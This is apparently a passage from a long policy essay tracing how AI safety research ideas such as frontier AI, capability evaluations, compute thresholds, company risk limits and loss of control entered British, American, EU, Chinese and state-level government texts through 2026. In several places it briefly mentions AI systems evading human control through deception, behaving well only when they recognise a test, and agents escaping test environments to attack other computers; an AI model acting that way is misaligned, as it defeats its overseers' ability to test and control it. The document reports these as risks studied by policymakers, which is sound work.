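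The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries and to the harm done by export controls, and suggests that governments start with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings and public health. Qing does not call for slowing down. The essay quotes Xi repeatedly and names no scientist, but a Party writer would probably do that wherever the idea came from, so the omission is weak evidence of its source. Earlier drafts, or the names of the people Qing consulted, would be better evidence.

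Two weeks before the essay, on 3 November, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system. Wang Ruomeng, an official there, also offered companies transition periods and sandboxes to experiment in. According to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), Wang called AI safety a problem that no single country could solve and praised a Chinese model for helping to deal with a recent international incident. On 31 July, the agency had already promised to work faster on an AI law, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law in November.

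### How much is this access worth?

Optimists can point to a steady rise in Chinese scientists' access. Scientists who could publish ethical norms through one ministry in 2021 had their own international body by 2025. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* published a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and Zeng (Peng and Zeng, 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). Three months later the White House pushed Burns out of the American testing centre within days. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on extreme risks from AI, lists statements by Yao, Xue and Zeng among reasons for hope.

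Sceptics reply that the Party welcomed these ideas where they suited it. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong the leaders think China's technology and economy are. The control was often political. For example, the safety assessments required by China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly concern politically sensitive content. A government that values stability will readily agree that AI must stay under control, whether or not it shares Yao's fears.

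Competition between the United States and China is another limit. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and for Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Experts quoted in the state-run *Global Times* saw his call as an attempt to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) describes a milder reaction outside government, where Chinese technology and policy specialists were sceptical, much like their counterparts in the United States, but did not reject the idea outright.

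The sceptics are more accurate about what the state has done so far. In their 2023 paper, Yao, Xue and their co-authors asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and the Beijing dialogue asked for red lines. China has not made either a legal requirement. The optimists are right that the scientists' access grew and that their explanation of the danger now appears in official texts, which the wish for stability or for a seat at summits cannot fully explain. The promised AI law would be a better test of the scientists' influence than another speech. If it requires Chinese developers to test for loss of control and to hold back models that fail, the government will have accepted a real disadvantage in its race with the United States to do something these scientists had asked for.

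## What did government-commissioned risk assessments say, and who acted on them?

Outsiders can rarely see what experts told China's government. Britain, the United States and the countries that met at Bletchley Park published several of the risk assessments they commissioned, so readers can compare the advice with what governments did. Governments most readily followed advice to do more research or add no new rules. Gladstone AI, a four-person American company, called for drastic legal limits, and officials adopted almost none of its proposals.

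### The British papers of October 2023

On 25 and 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak's government published two papers to inform the delegates. Officials drew partly on intelligence assessments for the main paper, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023). Eight outside experts, including Bengio, Christiano and Narayanan, commented on that paper, but the government did not ask them to endorse it.

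The UK government's *Frontier AI* reviewed published research and sorted the dangers into harms to society, misuse and loss of control. It said that AI models could give users some of the knowledge needed for biological or chemical weapons. But it was unclear whether the models gave users more than an ordinary web search would, because studies had not yet controlled for that.

The officials reasoned that an AI system would reduce human control only if it was disposed to do so and could overcome people's countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals the developers never intended, which nobody knew how to rule out. The models of 2023 showed early signs of being able to manipulate people and attack computers, but these abilities were too weak to pose a significant risk. The officials recorded that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely,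 while many others feared it could be permanent and catastrophic.

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote the other paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September. The office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, though many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely. It also worked with more than 30 experts on five scenarios for 2030.

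| Scenario | Who leads in AI | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | open-source developers, who combine systems into autonomous agents | agents hijack data and computing power to reach their goals, and attackers use them too |
| AI disrupts the workforce | large companies with capable but fairly narrow systems | unemployment and poverty rise, and the public turns against AI |
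| AI "Wild West" | a mix of companies, open-source developers and authoritarian states | fraud and other crime overwhelm the authorities |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | one large company that claims to have built AGI | testers cannot tell whether the system behaves well only because it recognises a test |
| AI disappoints | large companies, with smaller ones catching up | investors lose interest, while errors and misuse still hurt some people |

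The Office wrote the scenarios for policymakers to test their own plans against, not as forecasts, so it deliberately left out benign futures and new government measures. By the summer of 2026, agents were escaping from test environments and attacking other computers, much as in the first scenario, but most of them came from large companies, as in the fourth.

The main paper concentrated on evidence for the risks, which it acknowledged was a weakness in its method. It mentioned sceptics but did not show how good their evidence was. The Office for Science was more cautious about its sources, and noted that many people who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it.

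The officials mainly asked for more research, and within a week Sunak met that request by turning the taskforce into a permanent institute. But the taskforce had been recruiting since June, so the papers mostly supplied reasons for a policy he had already chosen. They influenced the summit's agenda more clearly. The first roundtable covered misuse and another covered loss of control, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

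The Office for Science had also listed possible safeguards, without recommending them. One was to require developers to report the training of large models. President Biden ordered this in the United States five days later, too soon for the British paper to have prompted the order. Britain still does not require such reporting by law.

### Gladstone's plan for licences and bans

The Gladstone report came out of persistent lobbying by specialists, which got the government's attention before ChatGPT was released. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had run an AI start-up, had been briefing American officials since 2021. The officials agreed the risks were significant but said other departments were responsible for them. In late 2021 the brothers found a State Department bureau that dealt with weapons proliferation and considered AI part of its job. It invited bids for a study in October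 2022, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

The brothers wrote the report with Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department. They spent 13 months on it and spoke to more than 200 people in governments, AI companies, cloud providers and safety organisations. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the plan's executive summary, warned of two catastrophic risks: that someone would use advanced AI as a weapon, and that its developers would lose control of it. It said competition between the companies made both risks worse.

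They proposed, among other things, that the United States should:

- create an agency that would license the development and release of frontier models;
- make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power;
- urgently consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences;
- hold developers liable for damage, under both civil and criminal law;
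- tighten controls on AI chips, pay for alignment research, and seek an international agency to monitor compliance.

They set the limits on computing power by starting from the "breakout timeline", their term for how long a newcomer would need to train a model as good as the best existing one. In their worked example, they aimed for a newcomer to need 18 months to match GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

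Critics attacked the Gladstone report's evidence and numbers. In *On the Gladstone Report*, Mowshowitz (2024), a blogger who shares many of the authors' fears, thought the report would not persuade an informed sceptic. To show that the leading companies were unprepared for a loss of control, it relayed the remarks of three people out of about 200. These could have been the three most worried, and he wanted to know what share of the rest agreed. He also thought the report ignored the best objections to regulation, that governments often write bad rules and that large companies learn to exploit them.

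The example limits were very low. Mowshowitz read the tables as putting any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in a class too dangerous to develop. By one estimate, OpenAI had used about twice that for GPT-4, which had been on the market for a year. TIME, however, understood the example limit to lie just above GPT-4. Gladstone replied that the figures only illustrated how to calculate a consistent set of limits, because any real figure would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted this but answered that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway, as he and another reviewer had already done.

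Other reactions were mixed. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" but also many real threats (Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*). Beall had left Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a political fundraising group that he launched the day the report came out. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* took this as a sign that the field was becoming more closely tied to politics. The launch made the report easier to dismiss as campaigning, though Mowshowitz noted that Gladstone had no money from effective altruists.

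### What happened to the licence

The licence is a good proposal to follow, because the American government eventually did something like it.

1. In March 2024 Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was very unlikely to ban large training runs "absent some kind of exogenous shock". He was discussing the ban, not the licence, but he pointed out that existing policy only placed extra duties on large models and did not forbid them.
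2. In June 2024 the State Department distanced itself from the work it had paid for. It called Gladstone's assessment "just one of many sources" and said that people in AI disagreed about how urgent the risk was, according to The Washington Times (2024).
3. In July 2024 Commerce Department officials listed licensing before release among the steps the government might take later, if it had strong evidence of danger.
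4. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order under which those officials had worked. His AI Action Plan that July relied on testing models together with their developers.
5. In early June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had alarmed officials, Trump signed his order on voluntary review of new models. Two members of Congress circulated a draft Great American AI Act in the same week, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that it would license outside auditors, who would check whether companies followed their own safety frameworks.
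6. That summer OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this approval made government permission a regular part of releasing a frontier model. It doubts that OpenAI agreed freely, because the company had seen how the government treated Anthropic. If the center is right, the United States now has part of what Gladstone wanted, but without the licensing agency or published rules that would have come with it.

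There is no evidence that officials got the idea from Gladstone. The alarm over Mythos explains the timing better, and others, including experts at RAND, had already proposed licensing in 2023. Allen's forecast has held up well. The government became stricter after a shock but still did not forbid anyone to train a large model.

### The Commerce Department looks at open weights

Biden's executive order had asked the Commerce Department to study models whose weights anyone can download. The task went to one of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). In February 2024, the same month Gladstone delivered its plan to the State Department, NTIA asked for public comments. It received 332 and also held two public events.

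NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) judged open models by their *marginal risk*, the danger they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. By this test, an open model that can explain how to make a weapon adds risk only if it helps more than a closed model or a search engine would.

The officials accepted much of Gladstone's case against open weights. Users can strip out a model's safeguards, and a developer cannot take the weights back once people have copied them. But open models also let poorer researchers and small firms take part, reduce the dominance of a few large companies, and let hospitals and banks keep their data private. The officials concluded that the evidence did not justify either immediate restrictions or a promise never to impose any. They advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds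 set in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed.

An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. Evaluators would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to the knowledge of an average adult. They would also ask where that person could get the materials, from a strictly regulated supplier to a local shop. The case for intervening would be stronger if the person needed less training and could get the materials more easily.

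The officials were also doubtful about limits based on size alone, and their example counts against both Gladstone's approach and Biden's. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, had too few parameters to meet the executive order's definition of a dangerous model, but it beat an older Meta model almost nine times its size on several tests.

The plan's main weakness is its timing. The officials wanted to restrict a model before its developer released the weights, but they admitted that evidence of danger might appear only afterwards. They therefore proposed watching closed models, which usually gain new abilities first, and measuring how long open ones take to catch up. They also conceded that marginal risk was "extremely difficult" to quantify, in a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

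Both Biden and Trump followed NTIA's central recommendation, which was not to restrict open weights for the time being. Trump went further and promoted them. The summary in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists support for open-source AI among the plan's aims. But this is weak evidence that NTIA changed anyone's mind, because a recommendation not to restrict something is easy to follow and Trump had his own reasons.

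### Bengio's international report

Britain asked Bengio to lead the scientific review commissioned at Bletchley. He presented an interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the first full edition at the Paris summit, where the hosts had other priorities. The second edition came out in February 2026.

About 100 experts wrote the first full edition. They summarised existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how to reduce them. The secretariat then collected comments from companies and civil society groups, and the writers decided which to accept. They recorded disagreements and recommended no policies.

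The British government says in its introduction to the work of Bengio and colleagues that neither governments nor industry influenced the content. Readers might doubt this, because governments nominate the advisory panel and the British institute houses the secretariat. Bengio's team has answered such doubts by limiting the panel's role. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says that panel members gave only technical feedback. The experts again had full discretion over the text of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

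The second edition concentrates on emerging risks and adds scenarios and forecasts, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Bengio and his colleagues found that AI had continued to improve rapidly, especially at mathematics, coding and working on its own (press release carried by AAP, 2026), but that safety practices were not keeping up (heise online, *AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

Australia had nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, to the advisory panel. The Australian government soon repeated the first of these findings, about improving capabilities, on a web page, last updated in June, about the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is the weakest kind of uptake, because few people disputed the finding and the page was about the report itself. It would mean more if ministers had cited the finding to justify a law or a budget.

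The finding about safety practices was more awkward for governments because it implied that action was needed. Their first chance to respond was the New Delhi summit later in February, where they made no binding commitments.

A review of published research also depends on what companies and academics choose to publish. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute used results from its own tests of models. This gave ministers evidence from their own staff, although the institute still needed the companies' permission to test a model before release.

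### Advice with and without recommendations

Bengio wrote for the governments at Bletchley, which included rivals such as the United States and China that were unlikely to agree on rules. His report made no recommendations, so they could all take part without promising anything. Gladstone worked for one bureau in one government. The bureau was deciding whether to add AI to the dangers it monitored, and Gladstone gave it a plan of action.

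Bengio's approach has lasted much better. His report has continued through changes of government in London and Washington, and 29 countries nominated panel members for the second edition, compared with 30 for the first. Officials can quote it without seeming to take sides. They can also do so without acting on it, and because it makes no recommendations, critics can't point to any that officials failed to follow. The report has gained a lasting place in international meetings, but no government has clearly made a decision because of it.

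NTIA made many recommendations, and two presidents followed the most important one, so Gladstone's failure does not show that advisers should avoid making them. The size of the demand probably mattered more. Gladstone wanted Congress to create an agency and threaten developers with prison, while NTIA wanted officials to monitor risks. Bengio also had a Turing Award and 100 co-authors, and NTIA was part of the government it advised. Gladstone had none of these advantages, so its failure to persuade officials may have had several causes.

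*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group set up at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, reviews the research and draws from it principles that state officials could consider when writing laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state and foreign laws on frontier AI and finds four common requirements: developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, look for dangerous capabilities in their models, and take steps to prevent catastrophe. None of the four requires developers to get a government's permission before training or releasing a model.

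## Which of the experts' ideas entered government texts, and which stayed?

Between July and October 2023, four ideas from AI safety research entered British or American government texts: frontier AI as a category, dangerous-capability evaluations, compute thresholds, and limits that companies set on their own risks. A fifth idea, loss of control, had appeared in a British AI strategy two years earlier. All five remained in use in at least one place after the political turn of 2025. The EU, California and New York have rules based on most of them, and Britain keeps them mainly as voluntary practice. The US federal government still tests models but has dropped the compute threshold.

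### One definition, phrase by phrase

AI companies already called their newest models "frontier" models when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the term a definition tied to danger. Its 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. On 7 September the British government renamed its taskforce after frontier AI and defined the term in nearly the same words (quoted in UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands*). Later that month officials published another definition for the Bletchley summit.

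| | Research paper, July 2023 | British taskforce, 7 September | British summit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | "highly capable foundation models" | "highly capable foundation models" | "highly capable general-purpose AI models" |
| What they can do | "could have dangerous capabilities" | "could have dangerous capabilities" | "can perform a wide variety of tasks" |
| To what degree | "sufficient to pose severe risks to" | "sufficient to severely threaten" | "match or exceed" today's best models |
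| What is at stake | "public safety and global security" | "public safety and global security" | nothing stated |

Fifteen of the 20 words in the taskforce's definition also occur in the paper's, in the same order, so whoever wrote the taskforce's definition had almost certainly seen the paper's. Whittlestone and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, who both helped write the paper, could have passed it on. Whittlestone was advising British officials, and Hogarth announced Siddarth's secondment to the Frontier AI Taskforce on the day of the renaming. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, by the law firm Bristows, also traces much of the summit's focus to the paper.

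The government used this definition for only 18 days before publishing the summit's version, which does not mention danger. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, says it builds on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors". One of these was probably the definition that four AI companies published when they founded an industry body in July, quoted in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. The summit's definition and the companies' both contain the words "can perform a wide variety of tasks".

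There was a respectable argument for the change, although it looks like a dilution. If frontier AI means dangerous AI, a regulator has to judge whether a model is dangerous before deciding whether the rules apply. Some of Anderljung's co-authors therefore preferred to define the frontier by how advanced a model is. British officials also kept danger in the summit's scope by naming misuse and loss of control as the two main risks.

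Neither version had much effect on decisions. Sunak had set up the taskforce in April and chosen safety as its main theme in June, before the paper came out. His government clearly used the paper's ideas in its texts, but there is little sign that the paper changed what the government did.

The term has since spread further than either definition. A bill in the US House of Representatives, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), has a title that abbreviates to the FRONTIER Act. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page now applies the term to any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The idea has had less success in Africa. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined African governments' AI strategies and public statements and found little about the risks of frontier systems, although Morocco had gone further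 than the others.

### Testing what a model could do

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and co-authors including Bengio, Christiano and Anderljung published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They wanted developers to ask whether a new model could do serious harm and whether it would tend to. Dangerous-capability evaluations answer only the first question. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues kept this division and asked for tests of both dangerous capabilities and "controllability".

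Governments quickly took up the experts' question about what a model can do. In July 2023 leading companies promised Biden to test whether their models could help with weapons and cyberattacks or copy themselves, and by September such tests were the British taskforce's main job. Governments have been slower to ask what a model tends to do, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour cannot verify the safety claims governments now want verified.

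Another objection, made in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), is that AI companies are replacing the safety assessments established in older fields of engineering with capability tests. Engineers who build critical systems, such as those used in defence, have to show that the systems are reliable and robust. A model that cannot help anyone make a nerve agent might still be far too unreliable to guide a weapon. The objection is sound for military and industrial uses, but the tests' inventors wanted to find out whether a general model should be released at all.

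The British and American governments both kept the tests. The renamed British institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AI performance was doubling every eight months in some areas. Trump's order of June 2026 asks companies for access to advanced models a month before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House said in August it had finished the framework for these evaluations, but disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the American tests still cover what the experts wanted.

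### What the compute thresholds measure

A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Training a language model takes roughly six such operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

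Biden's order applied above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The EU's stricter duties apply by default above 10<sup>25</sup>, a threshold one-tenth as high. Llama 3.1 was well over the EU's threshold but less than halfway to Biden's. A company with 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would need about a month to reach 10<sup>25</sup> and more than nine months to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

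Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned 10<sup>26</sup> in an appendix three months before Biden signed his order, but only as an example. Officials who wanted a round number above GPT-4 might have picked it on their own, and the order did not explain the choice. No publicly known model had used that much computing power, so the threshold applied to the next generation of models. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. European negotiators wanted to cover models already on the market, and the Commission said in December 2023 that 10<sup>25</sup> would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

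The paper's case for such a threshold was practical. It is simple and objective, a developer can work out before training whether the rules will apply, and a company that can afford so much computing can also afford to comply. But critics have several objections:

- **Efficiency.** Better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly capable models. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this and suggested lowering the threshold by a formula.
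- **Later improvements.** A developer can make a model more capable after training by giving it tools or more time to work on an answer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses no fixed threshold for this kind of reason, and treats the frontier as something that shifts with a system's tools, permissions and surroundings.
- **Copying.** A small developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers and so gain much of its ability with far less computing.
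- **Danger.** Size is a poor guide to harm. NTIA's comparison of two Meta models had already shown that a much smaller model can be the more capable one.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher and one of the paper's 24 authors, became a leading critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar point that September when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. He said that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed a different bill with the same threshold.

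Newsom's reversal makes some sense. A threshold can sensibly decide which developers have to test their models or publish their plans, because wrongly including a harmless model does little harm. It works much worse as a measure of danger. The Commission can change the EU's threshold, and California asks officials to review its definitions every year, but neither the EU nor California adopted a formula for updating them automatically.

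### Limits that companies set for themselves

Anthropic published the first "responsible scaling policy" on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals set out the general idea a week later. Under such a policy, a company names an ability in advance, such as helping someone with basic training to make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards it will need once a model has that ability. The company stops if the safeguards are not ready. It doesn't have to argue about how likely a catastrophe is, because it only has to say what it would do if the tests turned out badly.

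Five weeks later, British officials listed "responsible capability scaling" among the practices in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. The law firm Wiggin's *UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publishes paper on Emerging Processes* describes the government's paper as an attempt to gather the leading thinking on AI safety. The government was copying a company and a group of evaluators, so it is hard to say whether safety experts or industry had the influence.

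The idea reached its widest agreement in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, eight promises that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies agreed to set limits beyond which they would not develop or release a model, to assess risks before training as well as before release, and to put named people in charge with the resources to carry out the plan. But nobody could penalise a company for breaking its promises. METR counted 12 companies with such policies in 2025, fewer than had signed. The summit's agenda had also widened to include innovation, which *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes as an early sign of the turn that became obvious in Paris.

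In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause but kept its responsible scaling policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July. Critics cited the decision to drop the commitments in a statement covered by The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

In September Trump persuaded six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to sign a one-page White House accord. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that they agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu mentions no level of risk at which a company would have to stop.

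### Loss of control and a borrowed phrase

The idea that people could lose control of AI is much older than the other ideas, and no single paper can be credited with bringing it to governments. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, Britain promised to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence. Chinese officials called for human control of AI in the same month.

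The wording about AI evading human control in Biden's order probably came from a paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The paper gave four examples of dangerous capabilities, the last of which was "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order, signed less than four months later, used almost the same words for the last of its three examples. Its other two, weapons made by non-experts and cyberattacks, are also in the paper. The order omitted only the paper's example of personalised disinformation.

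This is better evidence of uptake than the British definition, because the phrase is unusual and the examples come in the same order. The words also had some legal effect, as part of the definition of the models covered by the reporting duties. But an interim compute threshold decided which companies had to report, so the borrowed phrase probably changed nobody's obligations while the order lasted.

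### After the political turn

After revoking Biden's order, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and national security in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old memorandum had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates". Trump's order on advanced models that month, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still describes advanced AI as a source of "new national security considerations", so he kept the concern about dangerous capabilities as a matter of security.

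The table shows where each idea stood in late 2026.

| Idea | Britain | US federal government | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | still the institute's subject | official usage now prefers "super intelligence" | covered as models with "systemic risk" | defined in law |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | voluntary | voluntary, mostly unpublished | required | developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risk |
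| Compute threshold | none | revoked | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Company risk thresholds | voluntary, since Seoul | voluntary controls and audits | in the code of practice | developers must publish them |
| Loss of control | named as a risk in plans for a cybersecurity bill | missing from the testing office's examples of risks | in the Act's preamble and the code | part of the definition of catastrophic risk |

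California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, combines all five ideas. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places most duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Legislators defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

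Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. Anderljung and colleagues had asked for disclosure and whistleblower protection. They had also suggested licensing, which California left out. A company can choose weak limits and still comply, but the state can fine it if it breaks the framework it published. Nobody could impose such a fine under the Seoul commitments.

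New York's legislators at first went further with the RAISE Act. The version they passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and removed the ban. It takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

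California legislators had already taken up these ideas when the federal government dropped them under Trump. State legislators did not need the president's invitation to act, and SB 1047 had used Biden's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> in early 2024, while his order was still in force.

In Britain the label changed more than the law. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could give official approval to systems that were not ready. *Position* says that the renamings in London and Washington and the new summit titles had separate causes, although all moved away from checking for catastrophic risks before release.

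### Counting words, comparing texts, tracing citations

Researchers have three main ways to trace an idea from a paper into policy, and each can mislead. The simplest is to count mentions. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared the share of US state committee reports that mention a given risk with the share of research publications that do. The researchers included every explicit mention, so a passing remark counted as much as a chapter.

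Words also change their meaning. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counted terms in OpenAI's publications and found that mentions of safety rose fivefold in 2023 and 2024. Mentions of "policy" had peaked much earlier, in 2017 and 2018, because the company was using the word in its machine-learning sense, the rule by which a system chooses its next action, rather than writing about government. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a count of Chinese texts could miss the renaming of the British institute, an example that *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) discusses.

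Comparing whole passages should be more reliable, but in one study the results depended heavily on which language model did the comparing. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), a paper from Japan's AI Safety Institute, used five models to score the similarity of ten policy documents, activity by activity. Three human experts who checked two pairs of documents largely agreed with each other, but less with the models. A similarity score also doesn't show whether one text was copied from another or both were copied from a third.

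Citations show the direction of influence, at least when officials give them. In *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated policy documents that cite a research article directly from those that cite it through another policy document. They also looked for articles linked to a policy by several routes, which may indicate a stronger influence. Their collection contained 9,963 documents on AI and related subjects, according to Information Matters. But *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) found that government documents are less likely to cite academic research than those of some other organisations. Officials behind the British summit definition, for example, acknowledged earlier definitions without naming any.

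None of these studies traces the five ideas from the experts' papers into law. The nearest attempt is by a critic, Deepak P. (2024), who noted in *AI Safety* that "safety" in the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly meant the safety of people, whereas a European Parliament press release of December 2023 referred to making AI safe. He concluded that the safety movement had made harm to people less prominent. The comparison is weak because a press release is not a law, and the final Act still aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

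Even a perfect measure of shared vocabulary would be weak evidence of influence, because officials can adopt a word without its purpose. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The next day, the US standards agency, NIST, updated its main AI page, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. A careless word count could therefore wrongly date the agency's concern with superintelligence to 2017. A word count could also miss influence in Europe, where the AI Act has no legal category called "frontier AI" but requires developers of the most powerful models to do much of what Anderljung and colleagues proposed.

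## What do budgets, staffing and legal powers show?

Judged by budgets and staff, AI safety experts' influence declined much less after 2024 than the change in official language suggests. Britain's AI Security Institute has about three times as many technical specialists as in May 2024, and its American counterpart has roughly the same budget as under Biden. But neither government has ever had the legal power to make a company submit a frontier model for testing, a power the EU has had since August 2026.

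### The institutes side by side

The table covers the EU's AI Office and eight countries' AI safety institutes or nearest equivalents. Most of the budget figures outside Britain and the United States date from October 2024, when *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* compared seven of these bodies. Question marks indicate missing information.

| | Founded | Budget | Technical staff | Legal basis | Can it compel testing? | Changes by late 2026 |
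|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2023 | £60m a year, plus a new £120m | over 100 | part of a ministry, no statute | no | "Safety" became "Security" in 2025; no more work on bias |
| United States | 2023 | $10m a year | about 12 in 2024 | a commerce secretary's decision | no | two new names, without "safety" |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | €46.5m to set up | 36 in its evaluation unit | AI Act | yes | wider supervision under the 2026 omnibus |
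| Japan | 2024 | ? | ? | under a government science council | no | ? |
| Canada | 2024 | C$50m in total | ? | ? | none known | ? |
| Singapore | 2022 | $37m to set up | ? | existing research centre | none known | became the safety institute in 2024 |
| South Korea | 2024 | ? | ? | part of a state research institute | none known | ? |
| France | 2025 | ? | ? | partnership of four existing bodies | no | ? |
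| India | 2025 | ? | ? | ? | none known | ? |

Budgets are a poor way to rank the nine bodies. Only Britain and the United States have comparable yearly figures, and the AI Office's start-up money was for regulating the whole European AI market as well as testing models. The legal difference is clearer, since the AI Office is the only one of the nine known to be able to compel a test.

### Is the American budget really one-eighth of the British one?

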